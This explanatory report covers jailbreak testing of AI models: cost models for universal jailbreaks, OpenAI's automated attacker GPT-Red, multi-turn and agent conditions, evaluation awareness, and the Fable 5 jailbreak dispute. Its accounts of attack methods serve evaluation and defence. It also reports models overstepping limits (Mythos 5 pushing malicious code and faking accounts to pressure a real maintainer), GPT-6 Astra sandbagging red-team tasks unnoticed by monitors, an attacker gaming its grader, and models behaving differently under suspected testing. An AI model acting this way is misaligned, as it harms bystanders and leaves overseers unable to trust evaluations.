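| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

An attack counts as a success here if it was universal in at least one of the five domains. The raw counts understate how much the expert helped, because the expert's pool was half the size of the random one. The attacks the expert chose succeeded at about 12 times the rate of the random ones on Grok and 26 times on Gemini. They also worked across three or more domains much more often.

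The expert mostly found more ways to exploit weaknesses that the random attacks had also exposed. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of these two models and the five domains by attack success rate, and the rankings for the two pools were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.93). Neither pool produced a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5 or for any domain on the two stronger models.

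Because the software switched blocks on and off independently when it built the random attacks, the tester can estimate what a block adds by comparing attacks that contain it with attacks that don't. Some popular blocks added nothing or lowered the success rate. The expert's attacks nearly always combined the same favourite blocks, so those blocks' effects are hard to separate. The 385 successes on Grok also closely resemble one another and reflect one person's judgement. FAR.AI's dollar figures leave out that person's working time.

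### Confirming a 75% success rate

To put a price on finding a universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues imagined an attacker who screens each candidate on eight requests and then tests the survivors on a larger sample. The size of that sample comes from a power calculation like the one for comparing two models. The attacker accepts a 5% chance of approving an attack whose true rate is only 75%, and wants an 80% chance of approving one whose true rate is 85%:

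samples = ((1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.10)²

The two terms come to 0.712 and 0.300. Their sum divided by 0.10 is 10.12, and its square rounds up to 103.

The 0.10 is the margin between the two rates. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the attacker needs 441 samples, and with 20 points only 21.

The attacker must require 85 successes out of 103 to get the promised 5% error rate, but the cost formula requires only 78, which is 75% of 103 rounded up. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 75% would reach 78 about half the time. The formula also penalizes borderline attacks, which lowers that chance to about 37%, still far above 5%. A tester who uses the sample size of 103 should therefore also require 85 successes.

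### The cost formula

In words, the expected cost of finding one universal jailbreak is:

price per call × calls per candidate × candidates tried before one works × penalty for near-duplicates

Each candidate gets eight calls, and the survivors get 95 more. Suppose a call costs one cent, 10% of candidates survive the screen, one candidate in 50 is universal, and the penalty is 2. The average candidate takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 calls, and the total is $0.01 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $17.50. Without the screen, every candidate would take 103 calls and the total would be $103.

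The penalty depends on how many building blocks the working attacks share. Ten identical attacks count as one, which multiplies the cost by ten. Two equally good attacks that share half of their combined blocks count as 1.33, which multiplies the cost by 1.5. The penalty is hard to justify for an attacker who picks candidates at random from a fixed pool, because the wait for the first success depends on how many attacks work, not on how alike they are. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block ten similar attacks with one fix.

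| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | none found | none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

For an attacker who skips the screen, the same calculation gives costs about five to eleven times as high.

Screening on three requests instead of eight would cut the attacker's typical cost for Gemini from $393 to $285, while screening on 30 would raise it to $979. But a three-request screen that requires two successes discards 16% of attacks with a true success rate of 75%. Though that loss is acceptable to an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, a tester who wants to count the effective attacks should pay for the longer screen.

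FAR.AI's headline figures of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are simple averages: the total spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The whole search therefore cost about $3,700 for Grok (63 jailbreaks at $58 each) and $5,000 for Gemini. These averages can differ widely from the modelled costs. For Grok in the cyber domain, the average is $24 and the modelled cost is $206.

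The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates one of these results. It says $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain. In the technical report, $58 was the average cost of an attack that was universal in at least one domain, and no attack was universal in biology.

All these prices cover model use by someone who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They leave out the work of writing the requests, collecting the building blocks and programming the software, and the cost of replacing banned accounts. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

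### What "more than $14,200" means

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Timm and colleagues report with 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost more than $14,200. Because all 1,000 random attacks failed, the rule of three implies that fewer than about 0.3% of the attacks in the pool work, so someone drawing at random would have to try at least 333 on average to find one that does.

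That is an average, so some attackers would succeed sooner. If 0.3% of attacks worked, 26% of attackers would find a working one within their first 100 tries. At that rate, a pool of 100 million attacks would still contain 300,000 that work.

The dollar amount is weaker evidence than the count of failures. FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 for biology on Grok and Gemini as for every domain on the two stronger models, both with and without the screen. The cost formula depends on each model's price and on screening, so it should normally produce different amounts. The $14,200 is therefore best read as a common label for "nothing found". The problem is clearest for Grok. If a random search costing $3,700 finds nothing, the rule of three supports a bound of about $1,200, a third of that sum, for the same kind of search.

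The ranking of the models doesn't depend on it. None of the 1,000 attempts against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, which gives each a 95% Wilson interval of 0% to 0.4%. The 18 successes against Gemini give an interval of 1.1% to 2.8%. These intervals don't overlap, so Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted this pool better.

But the bound holds only if the attacker combines the same 67 blocks at random and never changes an attack after seeing a refusal. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave explains that the test deliberately leaves out adaptive attacks, so it isn't the hardest possible. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute did adapt their attacks, and they broke GPT-5.6's safeguards against hacking requests, often within hours.

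The July results also don't cover models released since then. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has newer figures, including a 5.7% chance that one attempt at chemical misuse breaks Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Those are rates per attempt, so they aren't comparable with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks.

### Attackers that learn

Adaptive attacks were too expensive for FAR.AI's test, but OpenAI has trained a model to carry them out. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how this attacker learned by playing against other models, called defenders, which trained at the same time. Most of the training concerned prompt injection against agents rather than requests for harmful help. One round works like this:

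1. The software picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as making an agent leak private data.
2. GPT-Red writes a draft attack, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises the draft, as a human red-teamer would.
3. It submits one final attack, and the software throws away the results of the drafts.
4. Automatic checks reject the attack if it changes something that a real attacker couldn't control.
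5. The defender faces the final attack. Training rewards GPT-Red if the attack achieves its goal, and rewards the defender if it resists and still finishes its task.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find new ones.

Revising drafts makes better use of each call. In one experiment, an untrained attacker model that could revise its draft after each response succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent tries. The advantage grew with the number of calls.

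OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) compares the trained attacker with human red-teamers on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while the humans did so in 13%. Part of that gap comes from being able to practise on the target. GPT-5.5, without the special training, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and did much better when it could test drafts.

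GPT-Red's special training mattered most on hard targets. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 attack a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios. Both made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept making progress. A tester with a small budget can therefore get some of the benefit by letting an ordinary model revise its attacks.

Most testers cannot use GPT-Red because OpenAI will not release it, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports. Training it took about as much computing as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI can spread that computing over many tests and use the attacks to train its own models. OpenAI says human exercises take too long to produce enough examples for such training.

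### What learned attackers miss

GPT-Red is weakest on jailbreaks, the subject of this report. Wallace and colleagues say it has had less training on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, on multi-turn attacks and on attacks that use images. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI told reporters that human testers would continue to cover multi-turn and image attacks. The 84% figure therefore doesn't indicate how well GPT-Red would do in a test of, say, chemical weapons requests.

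Critics of automated red-teaming object that it only finds variations on known weaknesses. This is true of FAR.AI's static test, in which people supplied every building block, and partly true of GPT-Red. Early versions of GPT-Red often settled on one narrow style of attack when they trained against a single defender. Training against many different defenders reduced the problem, because an attack that beat one defender often failed against another.

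GPT-Red also produced a type of attack that was new to OpenAI, in which the target model mistakes hostile text for its own reasoning. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. Outside researchers independently discovered the same weakness at about the same time.

The objection applies better to the limits set on GPT-Red's search. Its designers chose the goals, the places where it may insert text and the rules for success. It can't detect a fault outside those choices, such as the server error that a participant in Anthropic's bounty programme exposed. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

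A learned attacker will also exploit mistakes in the grader, since training rewards whatever the grader counts as a success. One attacker scored successes by asking for replies in Chinese, because the automatic check treated Chinese characters as banned symbols. For jailbreaks, OpenAI rejects any attack that already contains the forbidden material and only asks the model to translate or reformat it. A tester who uses any optimising attacker should have people read a sample of its successes before reporting a success rate.

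Results need particular caution when a model was trained against the same attacker used to test it. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It reports that GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions, now work on GPT-5.6 Sol only 0.05% of the time. On scenarios and kinds of attack that Wallace and colleagues kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the set. They chose some of these attacks because they were especially strong, so these results overstate everyday risk. They are still better evidence than the 0.05% figure of how the model would handle an unfamiliar attacker. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks from the contest, although those dated from 2025.

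An automated attacker may also perform below its ability. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the model quietly underperformed on safety research tasks, including red-teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. If such a model finds no jailbreaks, the target may be strong or the attacker may have underperformed. Testers can include a target with a known weakness in every batch, under the same instructions, and discard the batch if the attacker fails to jailbreak that target.

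### Where to spend first

Static attacks are the cheapest place to start, and a weak model will fail them quickly. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of random attacks are universal, so a sample of 50 has a 96% chance of including at least one. Screening those 50 on 40 requests takes 2,000 calls. At Gemini's rate of 1.8%, the tester needs 165 attacks for a 95% chance. Once testing finds several universal jailbreaks, the developer can fix those before paying experts to look for more.

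If 1,000 attacks drawn at random from a pool all fail, another 1,000 failures would only lower the upper bound on the pool's success rate from 0.3% to 0.15%. The tester will usually learn more by spending that money on an attacker that can adapt, either a person or a model that revises its attacks.

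## What laboratory conditions leave out

Using fixed attacks is one of several simplifications that make jailbreak tests practical. Testers also tend to send single messages in English to a model without tools, often before the developer has finished the product around it. Each of these choices can make a test miss weaknesses that attackers could use.

| Condition | Common choice in a test | What it can hide |
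|---|---|---|
| Attack | Static | Attacks that improve after each refusal |
| Conversation | One message | Requests that build up over several turns |
| Language | English | Weaker refusals or filters in other languages |
| Input | Text | Requests that arrive partly in an image |
| Tools | None | Harmful actions during a long task |
| System prompt (the product's standing instructions) | None | Instructions that loosen or tighten refusals |
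| Access | Developer interface | Extra safeguards in the consumer product |
| Filters | Off | How much the filters would block |
| Version | Before release | Later changes to the model or filters |

Testing a model with its filters switched off is common and sometimes reasonable, because it shows what the model would do if an attacker got past them, which a test of the whole product can't show.

### How much the conditions change the result

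The web-browsing agents described earlier resisted nearly all fixed attacks but often failed when the attacker could keep revising the attack. Well-known fixed attacks can even make a model look safer than no attack does. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first unaltered and then with known single-message attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7% on average, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Those models may have learned to refuse anything resembling a familiar jailbreak, in which case the result wouldn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. They may also have failed to understand the altered prompts, or the graders may have made mistakes.

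Moving from one message to a conversation can make a much larger difference. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 commercial models with 2,006 single-turn prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Conley and Chang both work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. For eight of the 15 models, the single-turn and multi-turn ASRs differed by more than 15 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 18.1% to 73.4% and GPT-5.4's from 2.7% to 24.7%, while Amazon's Nova Lite had a multi-turn rate 35 points below its single-turn rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-turn rate, 2.2%, but Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate, 7.9%.

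The multi-turn rates are less precise than they would be if the attacks were independent, because the attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, about 97 per model. If all the attacks within a conversation succeeded or failed together, a multi-turn rate could be off by up to 10 points. A gap of more than 15 points would still be hard to attribute to chance. The cause of the gaps is less certain. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative rather than causal, and an attacker who gets several replies also has several opportunities to succeed.

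In the study, one setting could matter as much as the type of conversation. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn attack success rate by 45 percentage points in an otherwise identical test. People who use a product built on that model may not know whether reasoning is on. The study also left out products' own system prompts and filters, so its rates can't be taken as the rates customers would see.

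Evidence on how models behave with tools and on long tasks comes from an accident in July 2026, when UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, it runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled to find out what a model can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

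Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report AISI published in October, replayed that case in a simulation. They edited the summary the model used to continue its long task, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the maintainer. Once the summary contained about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 pieces. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 runs in 25 (95% Wilson interval 4% to 30%).

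Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since only three models showed clear gaps between words and actions when the question was just whether the maintainer was real. Nobody was trying to jailbreak the models, so these figures don't measure resistance to jailbreaks, but they do show that a model's answer to a direct question can be a poor guide to what it does in a long task. Many jailbreak tests consist entirely of direct questions.

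A finished product may answer a test prompt with a different model from the one being tested. When the filters on Claude Fable 5 flag a request, the product passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average, but it would happen far more often in a jailbreak test. A tester who doesn't record which model answered could count an answer from Opus 4.8 as a failure of Fable 5. Kovacs reports that when an outside researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

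Tests that use only English text don't measure how well a model resists jailbreaks in other languages or in images. A filter trained mostly on English may miss a request in another language that it would catch in English, and a filter that reads only text can't check an image.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model refuses more often when it recognises a test, the measured attack success rate will be too low, even if the other test conditions are realistic.

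Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed each model 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Their score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified harmful requests from StrongReject, a public collection used in jailbreak research, as tests at least 90% of the time, whichever question the researchers asked.

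These scores show what a model can do when asked, which may be more than it does unprompted. They also depend on which model wrote the real-use records. This factor explained 11% of the variation in the ratings, and ideally it would have explained none.

Models refuse more often when they mention a possible test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), the refusal rate was 63.3% when the model spontaneously mentioned being evaluated and 36.3% when it didn't. If the mention caused the whole difference, and the model mentioned a test in half of the laboratory runs but never in real use, laboratory tests would show a refusal rate of about 50%, compared with 36% in real use. But the difference may have another cause, because a blatantly harmful request could both look like a test and be easy to refuse.

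Researchers can test whether a model's beliefs about its situation affect its behavior by changing those beliefs. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 35 open-weight models with different framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests on average. This fell to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. A reminder that the answer mattered may have affected these models more than the idea of a test. The scoring method mattered here too, since a keyword rule applied to the same answers showed almost no change.

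Other experiments have found effects of different sizes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that stated awareness had little causal effect on open-weight reasoning models, and Aranguri and Bloom, who found that awareness caused more refusals in one model, Kimi K2.5. The effect probably varies between models, so a result for one can't be used to correct results for another.

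Models don't always behave more carefully when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. In one episode, though, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to a simulated test, then concluded that the test probably called for completing the task, and went ahead.

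AISI's October report describes the same problem in the most capable models. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 4.8 in 8%. The later Claude models did so in 1% or fewer. But their reasoning mentioned the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) much more often than Mythos 5's, which mentioned it in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement in Anthropic's models would carry over to real use.

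GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of runs, its reasoning correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. A model may behave worse than it would in reality if it concludes that its surroundings are simulated, because it expects no one to get hurt, or better if it concludes that someone is checking its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 had wrongly said that the real maintainer was simulated.

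The easiest precaution in a jailbreak test is to search the model's visible reasoning for mentions of a test, then report the ASR with and without the answers where such mentions appear. This misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down. Li and colleagues also recommend publishing a score for how easily models recognise the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

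### The Claude Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, a disagreement over what one jailbreak meant led the US government to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. Anthropic had built two products on the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 had much stricter filters and was meant for everyone.

Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None found a universal jailbreak, but they did find lesser ones, including one from AISI that worked in single-turn conversations. AISI extended it to long agent tasks within days, according to CNAS, which cites Anthropic's model card.

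Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, after learning of their report, the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the US and those working at Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

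The government treated the jailbreak as serious. According to David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Sacks argued that a way past the barrier between Fable and the hacking abilities of Mythos was almost certainly serious. The article also cites a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials hadn't raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

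Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known. It later tested the claim that Fable 5 had given the researchers something other models could not. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

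Outsiders disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. The Schneier on Security blog post *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated the restriction on cyberattacks as broken. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* pointed out that Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release. If Fable's safeguards were easy to get around, Fable could pose much the same danger. CNAS considered the severity unresolved and blamed the lack of an established process for judging it.

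Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that these outputs gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the method, because a few easy examples don't show how the method would perform on harder tasks. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. A stronger test would apply the same method to tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't, with an outside body choosing the tasks and grading the answers.

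Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company says researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

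### How both results could be true

The testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak is consistent with Amazon's discovery of a narrow one. Suppose a test has 100 hacking requests, and ten attacks each work on a different ten of them. Each attack has a 10% success rate, far below FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak, so the tester can correctly report finding none. But an attacker who knows all ten attacks can get an answer to every request.

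Testers should therefore also report the success rate of the best single attack (10% in this example) and the share of requests that at least one attack broke (100%). A long test doesn't replace these figures, because it bounds only the rate of whatever the testers were counting.

The definition of success also affected how people read the Amazon report. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. It says the known jailbreaks of Fable 5 fall within that margin. Amazon's method succeeded if success means getting any answer the filters should have blocked, but it failed, at least on the examples Anthropic examined, if success requires getting dangerous help that is unavailable elsewhere.

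### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale, developed with feedback from industry partners, for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level. CNAS had proposed a similar set of four axes a few days earlier.

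| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the output add to what attackers already have? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many different tasks does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | Not separate |
| How easily can others obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Does it work in long conversations and agent tasks? | Not separate | Depth |

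In Anthropic's version, a jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if one output is severe enough on its own, if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when it is assessed. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have scored high. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. A rating should include its date and the other models and tools used for comparison.

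An ASR helps measure breadth and gives some indication of how many attempts an attack takes, but the scale also includes capability gain, which requires a separate comparison with weaker models. The disagreement over Fable 5 was mostly about capability gain. Anthropic said the gain was close to zero, while Sacks assumed that the method gave access to Mythos's full abilities. A shared scale would have made it easier to see what they disagreed about, but settling the disagreement would still have required further tests. The result also depends on who does the scoring, since a developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to score them low.

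### Why more repetitions can't fill the gaps

Repeating a test reduces random error but adds no information about conditions the test left out. Cisco's single-turn rate for Gemini 3 Pro, 18.1%, came from 2,006 prompts, so its 95% interval is only about 1.7 percentage points either way. The multi-turn rate was 55 points higher. More single-turn prompts would have narrowed the interval without revealing that difference.

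A tester can work out how much an untested condition matters. Suppose 80% of attacks on a product are single messages and 20% are longer conversations, and a large test of single messages gives an ASR of 2%. The overall rate is:

overall rate = 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × the unknown rate for conversations

The unknown rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate lies between 1.6% and 21.6%. Testing more single messages can't narrow that range much. If the tester instead tries 100 independent conversations and all fail, the rule of three limits the unknown rate to about 3%, and the upper end of the overall range falls to about 2.2%.

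Even this calculation understates the risk from determined attackers, because they don't stick to a fixed mix. If conversations work better, they will use conversations every time. Their success depends on the attack success rate under the condition where the model is most vulnerable, and a test that skipped that condition can't put an upper limit on the rate.

Testing every combination is rarely possible. Nine conditions with two options each give 512 combinations, and testing 20 requests ten times in each would require 102,400 answers. Software testers often choose just enough combinations for every pair of options from different conditions to occur together at least once. For nine two-way conditions, six combinations are enough, which reduces the total to 1,200 answers. These can reveal a large weakness that depends on one or two conditions, such as a filter that fails in long conversations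 in another language, but are too few to measure it precisely. Some combinations also need the developer's help, since outsiders can't usually switch the filters off.

### Reporting the conditions

Maple and colleagues give a good example of a scope statement. They specify single-turn text attacks on open-weight models by someone who controls only the prompt, then list what they left out, including multi-turn attacks, images, tools and agents. Readers also need this information beside the results, because people often quote a percentage without the pages that qualify it. An invented test of 100 requests could present its results like this:

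| Conditions | Requests broken by at least one attack |
|---|---|
| Single messages in English, filters on | 2 of 100 |
| Conversations in English, filters on | 9 of 100 |
| Single messages in English, filters off | 31 of 100 |
| Other languages | Not tested |
| Images | Not tested |
| Agent tasks with tools | Not tested |

Averaging the first three rows would give 14%, which isn't the success rate of any real attacker. The headline figure should be 9%, labelled as the product's highest rate among the conditions tested. The 31% is the rate for the model without its filters, and it helps the developer judge how much the product relies on them.

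The table also needs the main entries from the test log, the form of access and the number of attempts allowed per request. If the developer changes the filters, as Anthropic did in June, the rows with filters on describe an earlier product until someone reruns those tests.

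## Testing against a release date

Developers have usually picked a launch date before testers begin, so even a well-designed test may have to shrink to fit the days available.

### How the days add up

FAR.AI's full plan of 1,500 attacks on 360 requests requires 540,000 runs for one model. Suppose the developer's API accepts 60 calls a minute and each run needs one call. A single pass then takes 9,000 minutes, or 6.25 days of continuous testing, and ten repetitions take 62.5 days. If three groups of testers share the limit equally, each needs almost 19 days for a single pass. Attacks that use a multi-turn conversation take longer, because every message from the attacker uses another call.

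Staged screening would cut a single pass to about 25 hours if it removed five-sixths of the runs, as in the earlier example. The human work is harder to shorten. The next table gives a schedule for the eight-expert exercise budgeted earlier, with assumed times for the other steps.

| Step | Working days |
|---|---|
| Get access, check the settings and filters | 2 |
| Experts attack the model for 80 hours each | 10 |
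| Specialists finish reviewing the findings | 5 |
| Developer fixes the weaknesses | 5 |
| Testers attack the fixed version | 5 |
| Total | 27 |

The static attacks and the automated grading can run in the background. Two specialists need about 107 hours each to review the 320 answers in the findings, so even if they start early in the attack phase, they finish about a week after it ends. The whole exercise takes more than five weeks, and longer if the developer has to retrain the model instead of adjusting a filter.

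A fix also makes earlier results out of date, because testers measured a system the developer no longer plans to release. Suppose 300 independent attacks all fail, which puts an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate by the rule of three. The developer then replaces a filter, and the testers have time for only 60 more attacks. If those fail too, the upper bound for the released product is about 5%. Combining the two runs would assume that the new system blocks everything the old one did. That is reasonable if the developer kept the old filter and added another, but not if it replaced the filter or retrained the model.

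This can leave a result unconfirmed, as happened with GPT-5.5. After AISI found a universal jailbreak for it, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. The Decoder reports that AISI couldn't verify how well the final configuration worked because of a configuration problem in the deployed version.

### How long outside testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the o3 model had only days, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One current tester called the change "reckless" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

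OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Former staff had also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, which are versions saved before training ends. The company said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models.

Published records partly support the Financial Times. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. The table adds GPT-5.6, using the period given in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

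| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Individual red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
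| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Four private red teams | Over a month |

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, had two to three weeks with o3, so not every outside tester was limited to a few days. The two figures for o3 come from OpenAI's system card and from METR. For GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before launch but didn't say how long those experts had access. The six months may therefore cover the whole programme rather than any one tester's access.

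The table shows no steady decline in testing time. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024, and the private red teams had over a month with GPT-5.6 in 2026. miclchen compiled the list with Claude's help and spot-checked it, and it is incomplete because it leaves out models with no published testing period. METR was also measuring abilities and SecureBio was testing knowledge of biology, so neither figure measures the time spent on jailbreaks.

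More recent complaints come from testers themselves. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that some get far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. It doesn't name those testers or the models they tested, so readers can't tell how common the problem is.

A short test can still find a serious weakness, as AISI's quick jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 showed. More time mainly helps when the experts find nothing. Four experts working eight hours a day put in 96 hours over three working days. If the discovery rate is constant, finding nothing in that time would suggest a rate of at most one jailbreak per 32 hours. Over 20 working days they put in 640 hours, and the limit falls to one per 213 hours.

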